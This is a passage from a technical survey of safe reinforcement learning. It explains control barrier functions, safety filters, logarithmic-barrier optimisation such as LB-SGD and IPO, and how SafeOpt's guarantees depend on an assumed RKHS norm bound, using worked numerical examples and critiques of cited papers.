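The simplest choice is α(h) = αh, with a positive constant α, so the condition becomes dh/dt ≥ −αh. If α is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 10 per second when it equals 10, by at most 1 per second when it equals 1, and not at all when it equals 0. A system that starts inside the set can approach the boundary but never cross it. This follows because the derivative of h·e^(αt) is (dh/dt + αh)·e^(αt), which the condition keeps at zero or above. So h·e^(αt) never decreases, and h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt), which is positive whenever h(0) is.

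For other choices of α, *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) relies on Nagumo's theorem, under which a system cannot leave the set if h is never decreasing on the boundary. The barrier condition guarantees this because α(0) = 0.

A controller that intervenes only at the boundary of the safe set changes its commands abruptly there, and the machine may chatter, switching rapidly back and forth. An older condition, dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the set, is too restrictive. It never lets the system get closer to the boundary than it already is, so a car could never close the gap to the car in front. The condition of Ames and colleagues lets the system move freely deep inside the set and restricts it gradually as it nears the boundary.

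### The smallest correction

In many machines the action u affects the rate of change of the state x linearly: dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u. The rate of change of h is then also linear in u, and the filter can find the best correction by solving

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

where u_L is the learner's proposal and ∇h is the gradient of h. This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly enough to repeat at every control step. With a single constraint, there is even an explicit formula for the answer.

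Suppose a robot is 1 metre from an obstacle straight ahead, α is 1, and the learner proposes moving forwards at 2 m/s and sideways at 1 m/s. With h as the distance to the obstacle, the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s, so the filter reduces the forward speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the learner had proposed 0.5 m/s forwards, the filter would have changed nothing.

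Ames and colleagues originally used the quadratic program to reconcile safety with a performance goal. In adaptive cruise control, one of their two simulated examples, the car must hold a speed chosen by the driver while keeping its distance from slower traffic. The program treats the distance as a hard constraint and the speed as a soft one, so the car slows down when the two conflict and returns to the chosen speed when the road clears.

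### A wall, a drift and weak brakes

A simple example is a vehicle at distance d from a wall, with a controller that sets its speed v directly. If h = d, then dh/dt = −v, and the barrier condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 1, the vehicle may travel at up to 10 m/s at 10 metres from the wall and 1 m/s at 1 metre. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, simulated this case with α = 3, a safety line 2 metres in front of the wall, and a controller that steered toward a target behind the wall. Objects that started beyond the line slowed down and stopped at it. One that started between the line and the wall backed out, because the condition requires h to increase where it is negative.

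A slope that the model leaves out might add a drift of up to 0.5 m/s towards the wall. At the full drift, with α = 1 and the vehicle travelling as fast as the rule allows, the distance d shrinks at d + 0.5 metres per second. From 10 metres away, the vehicle hits the wall after about 3 seconds, at 0.5 m/s. If the boundary were a painted line, the vehicle would come to rest half a metre beyond it. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that, under a small but lasting disturbance, the system may leave the set h ≥ 0 but stays in or returns to a larger set h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the disturbance.

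The engineer can prevent the crossing by tightening the rule to v ≤ αd − 0.5. The vehicle then never reaches the wall, even with the full drift, but when there is no drift it stops half a metre short. A larger α reduces this gap, to 0.1 metres for α = 5, but requires stronger brakes, because a vehicle that follows v = αd has to decelerate at αv.

Brakes matter because most vehicles cannot change speed instantly. Suppose the controller sets the acceleration u, and the brakes can slow the vehicle by at most b = 5 m/s². As in the earlier braking example, it needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 10 metres at 10 m/s. At 8 metres from the wall a crash is already unavoidable, although h = d still equals 8. Distance alone is therefore not a valid barrier. The function

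h = d − v²/(2b)

is valid, because its rate of change is −v − vu/b, which is zero under full braking. An action that meets the condition therefore exists wherever h ≥ 0. The table gives the highest acceleration that the filter permits at 10 m/s with α = 1.

| Distance to wall (m) | h (m) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −5 |

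The filter starts braking gently 20 metres from the wall and brakes fully only if the car is still moving at 10 m/s when it is 10 metres away. The set h ≥ 0 is also the car's viability kernel from the first section, but for weaker brakes. For a more complicated machine, finding a valid h can be as hard as finding the kernel.

### Learning the dynamics behind the filter

A learner that collects data on the drift can recover some of the lost half metre. If the data show that the drift is between 0.3 and 0.4 m/s, the rule v ≤ αd − 0.4 is enough, and with α = 1 the vehicle stops at most 0.1 metres short. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called RL-CBF. It starts from a rough model of the machine and fits a Gaussian process to the difference between the model and the machine's actual behaviour.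 The filter assumes the most dangerous difference within the confidence interval, so it becomes less cautious as the interval narrows.

The filter also changes which policy the learner should improve. If a driving policy proposes hitting an obstacle and the filter steers around it, an ordinary algorithm still improves the policy that proposed the crash. RL-CBF instead uses a neural network to approximate the sum of the filter's earlier corrections and adds it to the policy's next proposals, so that learning starts from the action the car took.

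Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The filter's model overestimated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. They combined the filter with two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and DDPG, and the pendulum never left the safe range during training with either. Without the filter, both algorithms violated the limit severely. Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum leaned near the edge of the safe range, because the learner proposed poor actions and the filter corrected them only as much as safety required. By the last policy, the filter had stopped intervening.

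In a second simulation, the learner controlled the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tried to save fuel. The filter had to keep the cars at least 2 metres apart, using a crude model of the learner's car and an inaccurate model of the neighbouring drivers. No filtered run broke this limit, while almost all the unfiltered runs had collisions, even late in training. DDPG never learned to drive well in this task, with or without the filter, so the result supports the main argument for filters, that they can keep a learner safe before it becomes competent.

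Cheng and colleagues claim in their theorem that the system stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ, but their proof starts from a confidence interval that holds for one prediction at a time. A guarantee for a whole run would need an interval that holds at every state and step simultaneously, as SafeOpt's does. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the stated probability. They also assume they are given a valid safe set, and acknowledge that computing one is difficult.

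### Learning the barrier itself

*Learning Barrier Certificates* (Luo and Ma, 2021) removes that assumption. Its algorithm, CRABS, starts with no model of the machine and a safe policy that earns almost no reward. The user specifies which states are unsafe, but not which safe-looking states inevitably lead to them. CRABS then repeatedly collects data safely, fits a model, trains a neural network as the barrier for the current policy, and improves the policy while keeping it within the barrier.

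The barrier must be positive at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state, and the policy must never lead from a state where it is positive to one where it is negative. Luo and Ma build the first two properties into the formula

h(s) = 1 − ln(1 + e^(f(s) − f(s₀))) − B(s),

where f is the neural network, s₀ is the starting state and B is a fixed function that is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, h is about 1 − ln 2, or 0.31, whatever the network's weights are. At an unsafe state it is always negative. Training only has to achieve the remaining property. The algorithm searches for states inside the barrier from which the policy might leave it under the worst plausible prediction, and adjusts the network to remove them.

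To explore, CRABS samples several actions from a noisier version of the policy and takes one that would keep the system inside the barrier. If there is none, it uses the certified policy's own action. On simulated tasks with two to four state variables, CRABS had no violations during training, whereas earlier methods had hundreds before they earned decent rewards. Even on a simple pendulum, the earlier methods had at least 80 unsafe trajectories. One task rewarded the agent for swinging a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees, so the agent could not do well by staying far from the limit. Luo and Ma do not claim a formal guarantee, because the search for bad states may miss some and a neural network's estimate of its own uncertainty may be wrong.

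An error in the learned barrier or in the predicted next state can make the filter approve an unsafe action. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the margin needed to cover prediction errors. Their agent knows neither the dynamics nor the safe set, but a simulated laser scanner tells it which nearby states are safe, so it can learn where obstacles are without hitting them. It plans ahead and accepts only actions that keep the expected next value of the barrier h at or above 0.95 times its current value. They prove that this condition holds in the real system if the predicted value exceeds the threshold by at least L(ε₁ + ε₂), where L is the barrier's Lipschitz constant, ε₁ bounds the error in the predicted average state and ε₂ bounds how far the model understates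 the spread. With L = 1 and errors of 0.02 and 0.01, the margin must be at least 0.03. Training encourages such a margin, but nobody knows ε₁ and ε₂ for certain. The learned safe set must also lie inside the true one.

Random disturbances cause a further problem over long runs. If h can shrink by 5% at every step, the system may end up close to the boundary, where a small disturbance is enough to push it out of the safe set. Kaypak and colleagues give an upper bound on the probability of leaving the set within K steps, which depends on 0.95^K times the starting value of h. This bound can be informative over their 25-step planning horizon, but over one of their 1,000-step episodes, 0.95^K is practically zero and the bound is too close to 1 to be useful.

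*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) uses a barrier designed for random systems. The barrier is a function B that is low at the start (at most η) and high in every unsafe state (at least ν). If the expected value of B rises by at most c per step, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most (η + cT)/ν. With η = 0.05, ν = 1, c = 0.0002 and T = 1,000, the bound is 25%. The paper's algorithm, KBSE, estimates B and c from the data it collects while learning.

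The table gives training results for seven simulated tasks. The last column gives KBSE's reported lower bound on the probability that its final policy stays safe for a whole episode.

| Task | Training steps | Violations | Per 1,000 steps | Safety probability of final policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 50,000 | 4,211 | 84 | 0.643 |
| Mountain car | 50,000 | 342 | 7 | 0.572 |
| Inverted pendulum | 200,000 | 24 | 0.1 | 0.972 |
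| Hopper | 600,000 | 5,250 | 9 | 0.958 |
| Walker | 600,000 | 7,289 | 12 | 0.915 |
| Ant | 600,000 | 105,113 | 175 | 0.729 |
| Humanoid | 1,000,000 | 923 | 0.9 | 0.872 |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the phrase "safe exploration" in the title. Majumdar and colleagues say they allow violations up to a certain probability, and attribute those in training to cases where the optimisation had no solution. The algorithm as printed suggests a simpler cause. It looks for a safer action only when the current state is already unsafe, so it helps the agent recover from violations but does not prevent them. Majumdar and colleagues also report that violations became much rarer later in training. This is true for the inverted pendulum, where 90% of violations occurred in the first 7% of training. For the pendulum and the mountain car, 90% of violations occurred in about the first 82% of training,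 compared with the first 90% if they had been evenly spread.

The final policies did better in testing, with no violations on five of the seven tasks, including the ant. The reported safety probabilities are less certain, because the printed formula for c takes a minimum over states, but a bound that holds for every state needs a maximum. KBSE is therefore more convincing as a way to find a safe final policy than as a way to explore safely.

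### Training with the filter and then removing it

A learner that always acts through a filter may come to depend on it. This is a problem for humanoid robots, which have limited computing power and only noisy estimates of their own state, so a filter may not work well on the real machine. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses the filter only during training in simulation, and adds a penalty that grows when the learner's proposed action breaks the barrier condition or differs from the filter's correction. The filter keeps the learner's actions safe during training, while the penalty discourages it from proposing unsafe ones.

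They compared four ways of training an agent to cross a two-dimensional space with randomly placed obstacles. The table gives the share of 1,000 random test environments in which the agent reached its goal.

| Training method | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

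When the filter was removed, the agent trained with only the filter performed worse than an agent trained without one. The filter had corrected its bad proposals but gave it no incentive to stop making them. The penalty accounts for most of the improvement in unfiltered performance, and the difference between 92.7% for the combined method and 91.9% for the penalty alone is small enough to be chance. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the agent's motion, the combined method fell only to 91.7%, while the penalty alone fell to 87.6%. This larger difference is better evidence that the filter improves the final policy.

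The team then trained policies for a Unitree G1 humanoid robot and ran them on the real machine without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when the operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed steps 30 centimetres high, but caught its feet on them and stumbled when it ran a policy trained without the barrier terms. The filter prevented violations only in the training simulator, where they do no damage, and nothing enforces the barrier condition on the real robot, where a fall matters. An engineer might want to keep the filter if the hardware can run it, given the 7.3% of environments in which the unfiltered agent failed to reach its goal.

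### Acting only at intervals

The invariance argument assumes that the controller can adjust its action continuously, but a computer holds each action for a short time Δt. In the wall example, a vehicle that travels at αd for Δt seconds ends up at distance (1 − αΔt)d. With α = 1, a vehicle that updates its speed ten times a second covers 10% of the remaining distance in each step. One that updates every two seconds hits the wall during the first step.

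Curved boundaries make even short steps slightly unsafe. A robot following the inside wall of a round arena moves in a straight line during each step and drifts outwards. For a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(αΔt),

where h(0) is the starting value and μ is the largest error from treating h as linear over one step. In an arena with a radius of 1 metre, a robot moving along the wall at 1 m/s drifts outwards by about 5 millimetres in a step of 0.1 seconds. With α = 1, that error allows h to fall to about −5 centimetres. Steps of 0.01 seconds reduce this to about −5 millimetres. An engineer can therefore deal with the problem by using a faster controller and a small margin, provided that the sensors and the model are fast enough too.

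### When no action satisfies the condition

Kushwaha and Biron list infeasibility and deadlock as the open problems for barrier methods in reinforcement learning. Infeasibility means no available action meets the condition, so the quadratic program has no solution. This can happen when the brakes are too weak for the chosen h, a disturbance has pushed the system out of the safe set, or two constraints conflict. For example, a car between two lorries may be unable to keep its distance from both.

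Cheng and colleagues let the program miss the safety requirement by an amount ε, with a very large penalty, so that it always returns an action. If ε never exceeds a known maximum ε_max, the system stays in the larger set h ≥ −ε_max/η, where η is the fraction by which h may normally shrink in one step. With ε_max = 0.1 and η = 0.5, h may fall to −0.2. Whether this is acceptable depends on what lies just outside the boundary. Kaypak and colleagues have the agent restart its search up to five times. If it still finds no permitted plan, it ignores the reward and chooses the actions that most improve the safety margin.

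Moon and colleagues plan for failure by defining two boundaries, a safety line and a wall beyond it. They scale h to be 0 at the safety line and −1 at the wall, and replace h in the condition with h/(h + 1). This makes little difference near the safety line, but the required correction grows without limit as the object approaches the wall. They tested the new filter on an object whose acceleration the controller sets, starting at 25 m/s towards the wall. A standard filter, designed to keep speed below 4.5 times the distance to the safety line, failed to prevent a crash from 4 metres or from 1 metre away, because the object started too fast for the guarantee to apply. The new filter prevented both crashes.

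But neither simulation limited the acceleration. Stopping from 25 m/s within 4 metres takes at least 78 m/s², about eight times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car's brakes can deliver. The two-layer barrier is useful when the machine can produce more force than the barrier requires. Otherwise, the engineer has to choose an h that accounts for the machine's limits, as one based on braking distance does.

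### Safe but stuck

A filter can also stop a robot from reaching a goal that it could reach safely. Suppose a controller always steers the robot straight toward its goal, and a long flat obstacle is in the way. When the robot reaches the obstacle, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle and keeps the part that runs along it. The robot slides along the face to the point nearest the goal, where the proposed velocity points directly into the obstacle, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If something nudges the robot sideways, it slides back to the same point. If the obstacle is a small round pillar, the sideways part of the velocity carries the robot around it, and the robot gets stuck only if it approaches exactly head-on.

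Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that such resting points can appear even in a linear system with one convex unsafe region. They derive the conditions under which nearby trajectories also end there, and propose a modified quadratic program that avoids resting points on the boundary. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) extends the analysis to general systems in which the action enters linearly, locates all possible resting points, and proposes another modified program.

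A stuck robot breaks no safety limit, so a test that counts only violations would not detect that it is stuck. Getting stuck still limits exploration, because a learner that keeps stopping at the same point collects almost no new data. Random variation in its actions can free the robot from the front of a pillar. At the long flat obstacle, though, the robot tends to slide back, so either the learner has to discover a route around the end or the engineer has to change the filter.

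## Logarithmic barriers: building the limit into the learning objective

A logarithmic barrier is a term in the learning objective that makes settings near the limit score worse, so the learner's own updates move away from it. Unlike a control barrier function, which blocks or corrects individual actions, it does not check an action before the machine carries it out. The advantage is that the learner needs no model of the machine, only measurements of how far the current settings are from the limit.

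Write the task as minimising f₀(x) subject to fᵢ(x) ≤ 0 for each of m constraints. Here x stands for the settings, f₀ is the reward with its sign reversed, and −fᵢ(x) is the margin left before constraint i breaks. For the robot arm, the margin is the clearance minus the safety threshold. The barrier method drops the constraints and minimises

f₀(x) − η Σ log(−fᵢ(x)),

where η is a small positive number that the designer chooses. As a margin shrinks to zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so the objective grows without limit.

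Suppose the task is to maximise x subject to x ≤ 1. The learner maximises x + η log(1 − x), whose slope, 1 − η/(1 − x), is zero at x = 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the learner therefore settles at 0.9 instead of 1. A smaller η brings it closer to the limit.

Unlike the barrier, a penalty is zero until the learner crosses the limit. The table compares the barrier with a penalty of 5 for each unit by which x exceeds 1. The reward pushes x upwards with a constant force of 1.

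| x | Barrier's push back (η = 0.1) | Penalty's push back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.01 | undefined | 5 |

With the penalty, the best setting is exactly 1, so a learner that hovers around it will keep crossing the limit. The barrier moves the best setting inside the limit, which leaves a margin but reduces the reward somewhat.

### A large step can jump over the barrier

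Learners usually improve x by gradient steps, which add the slope times a step size to x. At x = 0.5 the slope is 0.8, so a step size of 0.5 takes the learner to 0.9, but a step size of 1 takes it to 1.3. The larger step skips over x = 1, so the learner never evaluates the objective there, where it is infinite. Beyond the limit the logarithm is undefined, but a program that applies the slope formula anyway gets 1 − 0.1/(1 − 1.3), or about 1.33, which moves x even further past the limit.

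Noise can cause the same failure. The barrier's push is η divided by the margin, so a small error in a small margin has a large effect. If the true margin is 0.1 and the learner measures 0.15, the push drops from 1 to 0.67, and the learner moves towards the limit when it should stay where it is.

### How LB-SGD limits each step

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine the barrier with a rule for choosing the step size. Their algorithm, LB-SGD, applies stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps along a noisy estimate of the slope. It needs a starting point with a positive margin on every constraint. It also needs a known smoothness constant M for each constraint, which limits how fast the constraint's slope can change. Each round has four steps:

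1. Measure the objective and the constraints n times at the current settings, and average the results.
2. Compute a lower confidence bound α on each margin, and an upper bound θ on how steeply each constraint changes in the direction of the planned move.
3. Estimate the slope of the barrier objective.
4. Move along it by a distance of at most α/(2θ + √(αM)), using the smallest such value over all the constraints.

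The distance limit ensures that no step uses more than half of any remaining margin. With α = 0.5, θ = 1 and M = 2, the learner may move at most 0.17. The constraint can then change by at most about 0.19, which is less than half of the 0.5 margin. An earlier version of the method used a Lipschitz constant instead. That constant has to cover the steepest slope anywhere in the safe set, so it makes the learner too cautious where the constraint is nearly flat.

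A second limit on the step size keeps the barrier's slope from changing too much within one step. In the example above, with both limits, no noise and a start at 0, the learner moves to 0.5, 0.75, 0.797, 0.823 and 0.840 in its first five steps. It approaches 0.9 more and more slowly and never crosses 1.

If the learner can measure values but not slopes, it estimates the slopes from trials at random nearby points. These trials must be safe too, so LB-SGD limits their distance much as it limits its steps. It draws the points from a sphere because a Gaussian distribution would occasionally place one far outside the safe set.

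The safety proof resembles SafeOpt's. If the current settings are safe and the bounds hold, the next settings keep at least half the margin, so they are also safe. With m constraints, T steps and a failure probability of δ for each check, all the settings are safe with probability at least 1 − mTδ. Covering a long run doesn't widen the confidence intervals much. For two constraints, 1,000 steps and a total risk of 1%, δ must be 0.000005, which makes the intervals about 1.6 times as wide as for a single check at 1%.

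### Why it needs so many measurements

Usmanova and colleagues prove that the margins never fall below a fixed multiple of η. At a margin of about η, an error e in the measured margin changes the barrier's push by about e/η. To keep this change below η, e must be about η². Averaging n readings reduces the error by a factor of √n, so n has to grow as 1/η⁴. Halving η therefore takes 16 times as many measurements per step.

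The total number of measurements also depends on the shape of the problem. In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global minimum, and in a strongly convex problem the objective also curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The table shows how the number of measurements grows as the permitted error ε shrinks, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Problem | Steps | Total measurements | Increase when ε halves |
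|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | 1/ε | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| Convex | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Non-convex | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁷ | 128 times |

If the learner can measure only values, the totals also grow with the square of the number of settings, d. For non-convex problems, which include most robotics problems, the theorem guarantees only a point where no small change helps much, which may be far from the best safe settings.

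The barrier accounts for some of the measurements required. *Safe Primal-Dual Optimization with a Single Smooth Constraint* (2025) criticises LB-SGD for needing 1/ε⁴ measurements per step and replaces the barrier with a Lagrange multiplier. For one smooth constraint, its method needs a total of 1/ε² measurements for strongly convex problems, 1/ε⁴ for convex ones and 1/ε⁶ for non-convex ones.

### Compared with safe Bayesian optimisation

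LB-SGD does little computation per step, whereas SafeOpt has to search the whole space of settings to choose its next trial. Usmanova and colleagues compared LB-SGD with SafeOpt and LineBO, the line-by-line method that Kirschner and colleagues used at SwissFEL. The table gives their computing times in seconds on a simple convex problem whose best point lies on the boundary. For three and four settings, they used a faster heuristic version of SafeOpt.

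| Settings | LB-SGD | LineBO | SafeOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 17.8 | 114.4 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 40.8 | 212.5 |

On another problem with 20 settings, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and LineBO took 1,038. LineBO also tended to get stuck on this problem, because only a narrow range of directions near a boundary is both safe and useful, and a randomly chosen line is less likely to fall in that range as the number of settings grows. LineBO did not get stuck when the best point was well inside the safe set.

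When each robot trial takes a minute, the number of trials matters more than computing time, and LB-SGD's advantage in trials was smaller. It needed fewer trials than both rivals on the convex problem with four settings, but only matched LineBO on a harder non-convex one. The noise in the convex test had a standard deviation of only 0.001, and LB-SGD took only one or two measurements per step, so the test revealed little about the method's main weakness. SafeOpt still looks like the better choice when there are few settings and trials are noisy and expensive.

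### Policies with a barrier but no guarantee

In reinforcement learning, x becomes the parameters of a policy, and the margin becomes the cost budget minus the policy's expected cost. Interior-point Policy Optimization, introduced in *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019), adds a logarithmic barrier to the objective of PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each new policy close to the last one. The barrier's weight is 1/t, so a larger t corresponds to a smaller η. Liu and colleagues prove that using the barrier lowers the achieved objective by at most m/t, where m is the number of constraints. For one constraint and t = 20, this bound is 0.05.

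This result applies to the optimum, not to the policies reached during training. IPO uses a fixed learning rate and never checks whether the next policy will stay within budget. It also needs a safe initial policy. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent collects apples and must avoid bombs. A random initial policy hit about 0.8 bombs per episode, and the main experiment's limit was 0.1, so training apparently began where the logarithm is undefined.

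With a looser limit of one bomb, Constrained Policy Optimization let the number of bombs rise to about 1, while IPO reduced it to about 0.25, because the shape of its barrier kept driving the number down after the agent had met the limit. Both earned nearly as much reward as agents without any limit. IPO did less well in later tests by Belouadah and colleagues, who ran it on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25. Its final cost was above the limit in eight of them, by between 0.6 and 9.7.

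LB-SGD's step-size rule can help even when its assumptions fail. Usmanova and colleagues used LB-SGD to train a policy with about 588,000 parameters that steered simulated robots from camera images. They first trained each robot to reach a large goal area, to get a safe starting policy, and then shrank the area. With an augmented Lagrangian, costs rose rapidly after the change because the multiplier had to readjust. With LB-SGD, all three robots stayed within budget but earned slightly less reward. The theorem does not cover this result because the cost estimates came from an imperfect learned model. The first stage of training also had no safe starting policy. ActSafe, by As and colleagues, later used the same optimiser for its image-based policies.

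### A guarantee for every policy

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, proved that with a version of LB-SGD, every policy during training satisfies the constraints with probability at least 1 − mTδ. Their version runs the current policy n times, uses those runs to estimate the expected reward and costs and their gradients, and adjusts the step size for the errors from cutting each run short. The last policy is also close to globally optimal if the policy class is rich enough and its policies keep some randomness.

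The total number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for an earlier algorithm that guarantees only zero violation on average over training. For one constraint, the number of runs per update also contains the factor (1 − γ)⁻¹⁴, which is 10¹⁴ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The theorem therefore shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but its bound is too large for an engineer to use. In a small grid world, Ni and Kamgarpour found that IPO could also stay safe once they had tuned its step size by hand. LB-SGD calculated its own step sizes, which matters on a real machine because tuning by trial and error could cause violations.

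The guarantee covers each policy's expected cost, which makes it the weakest of the three guarantees described in the first section. A policy that counts as safe can still exceed the limit in some episodes, and the algorithm may run it many times to measure how far its expected cost is below the limit.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the guarantee to learners that receive no numerical reward or cost. People compare pairs of responses, for example from a language model, and judge whether single responses are acceptable. The algorithm turns the proportion of favourable answers into an estimate of the margin. It also runs slightly altered copies of the policy to find the slope, and the proof covers these copies too. In tests on a synthetic problem and a language model, the method kept a positive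 margin throughout, while a Lagrangian method repeatedly broke the limit but came closer to the best reward.

Chen and colleagues' bound on the number of human judgements grows as 1/ε⁸ + d⁵/ε⁷, where d is the number of policy parameters. They point out that the leading term does not depend on d, but it is larger than the second term only if ε is below 1/d⁵. With ten parameters and ε = 0.1, the first term is 10⁸ and the second is 10¹².

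### Where progress stalls

If noise reduces the lower bound on a margin to zero, LB-SGD runs out of safe steps and stops before reaching a good solution. The proofs rule this out by assuming that near the boundary the learner can always find a direction that increases all the small margins at once. A narrow corridor can violate this assumption, because moving away from one wall brings the robot closer to the other. Ni and Kamgarpour show that without the assumption the margin can shrink to around e^(−1/η), which is about 0.00005 for η = 0.1. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin, so learning would practically stop.

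For the same reason, starting from a point that is only just safe is of little use. A learner that starts with a margin of 0.01 needs about 10,000 times as many runs for its first step as one that starts with a margin of 0.1, and that step can be only about a tenth as long. The learner cannot start exactly on the limit, even though doing so would break no constraint.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, avoid the problem by changing the barrier near the limit. Their barrier is logarithmic until the margin falls to 1/τ², where τ is a constant, then continues as a straight line with slope τ. The objective is then finite everywhere, so training can start outside the limit and recover from violations, but the barrier still pushes back before the learner reaches the limit. However, this push can never exceed τ. With τ = 10,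 the learner in the earlier example still stops at 0.9. If the reward rose by 20 per unit of x instead of 1, a true logarithmic barrier would stop the learner at 0.995, while the modified one would let it cross the limit and keep going.

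## Can the assumptions behind a guarantee be known in advance?

Nearly every guarantee described so far depends on numbers that someone must supply before learning starts. LB-SGD needs a smoothness constant, a control barrier function needs a limit on the errors in the machine's model, and SafeOpt needs a Lipschitz constant and an upper bound B on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. If one of these numbers is too small, the proof no longer applies, and a safety violation may occur before anyone notices the error. B is the most disputed, and Fiedler and colleagues measured what happens when it is wrong.

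### SafeOpt with the wrong constant

Nobody knows the true norm for a real machine, so Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt on artificial functions. Each function was a randomly weighted sum of randomly chosen smooth curves on the interval from 0 to 1, scaled to a norm of exactly 10. The safety threshold was 0.2 standard deviations below the function's average value, which made part of the interval unsafe. The noise was Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. They gave SafeOpt the correct noise level and kernel, and a Lipschitz constant about 10% above the true one. Each run started from a random safe setting.

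On one of these functions, SafeOpt with the customary β = 2 broke the limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. It never broke the limit with a valid β, calculated from the true norm of 10 and δ = 0.01. When Fiedler and colleagues calculated β from a norm of 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs had violations, although δ = 0.01 should allow only about 100.

They chose this function because it was one on which SafeOpt violated the limit unusually often. The table gives the results for all 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each. Final performance is 0% if the recommended setting only just meets the threshold and 100% if it is the best possible.

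| Version | Runs with violations, average | Runs with violations, worst function | Runs that did not start | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Norm set to 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Picking the worst function is fair because SafeOpt's theorem is supposed to hold for every function that meets its assumptions, and an engineer has one machine, not an average of 100. Averages can also hide the problem. With the norm set to 2.5, violations occurred in 0.86% of all runs, within the permitted 1%, but on the worst function they were 13 times as frequent as the guarantee allows.

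### Why engineering knowledge does not supply the norm

The valid β came from a newer formula than the one in the original SafeOpt paper. For Gaussian noise with a known variance s², it is

β = B + √(2 ln(det(I + K/s²)/δ)),

where K is the matrix of covariances between the tested settings and det is the determinant. A computer can calculate the second term from the trials so far. B has to come from somewhere else.

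For a function made of copies of the kernel centred on points xᵢ, with weights aᵢ, the squared norm is the sum of aᵢaⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs. An engineer might know how much a drone's tracking error changes when a gain changes by 0.1, but can infer little about the weights from this. Knowing how quickly a function changes can be very different from knowing its norm, as a single bump shows. With the squared exponential kernel of length-scale 1, k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2), a bump of height 1 and width w, f(x) = exp(−x²/(2w²)), has squared norm w²/√(2w² − 1).

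| Width w | Steepest slope | RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
| 0.71 | 0.85 | 2.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | infinite |

Narrowing the bump from 0.71 to 0.7 barely changes its slope, and an engineer could not see the difference on a plot, but the norm jumps to infinity, so no value of B is large enough. Other kernels, such as the Matérn kernel used for the drone, are less extreme. Still, Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic prior knowledge into a number. Some give only lower bounds. Others help with intuition, for instance by treating the norm as an energy that is high for rapidly varying functions.

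The obvious response is to choose a huge B, but this stops the learner from exploring. Return to the earlier example with a threshold of 0, a mean of 1 at the seed and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. If the mean stays at 1 and δ is 0.01, the learner needs this many readings before it can certify a new setting:

| Assumed B | β after the first reading | Readings needed at the seed |
|---|---|---|
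| 2.5 | 6.8 | 1 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 3 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 7 |
| 100 | 104.3 | 111 |

The number of readings a learner needs grows roughly with the square of B, the assumed bound on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues gave each run 20 trials in their main comparisons, so a learner that set B to 100 when the true norm was 10 would have used them all without trying a point outside the seed. The norm is also so hard to interpret that nobody can say which values of B are cautious.

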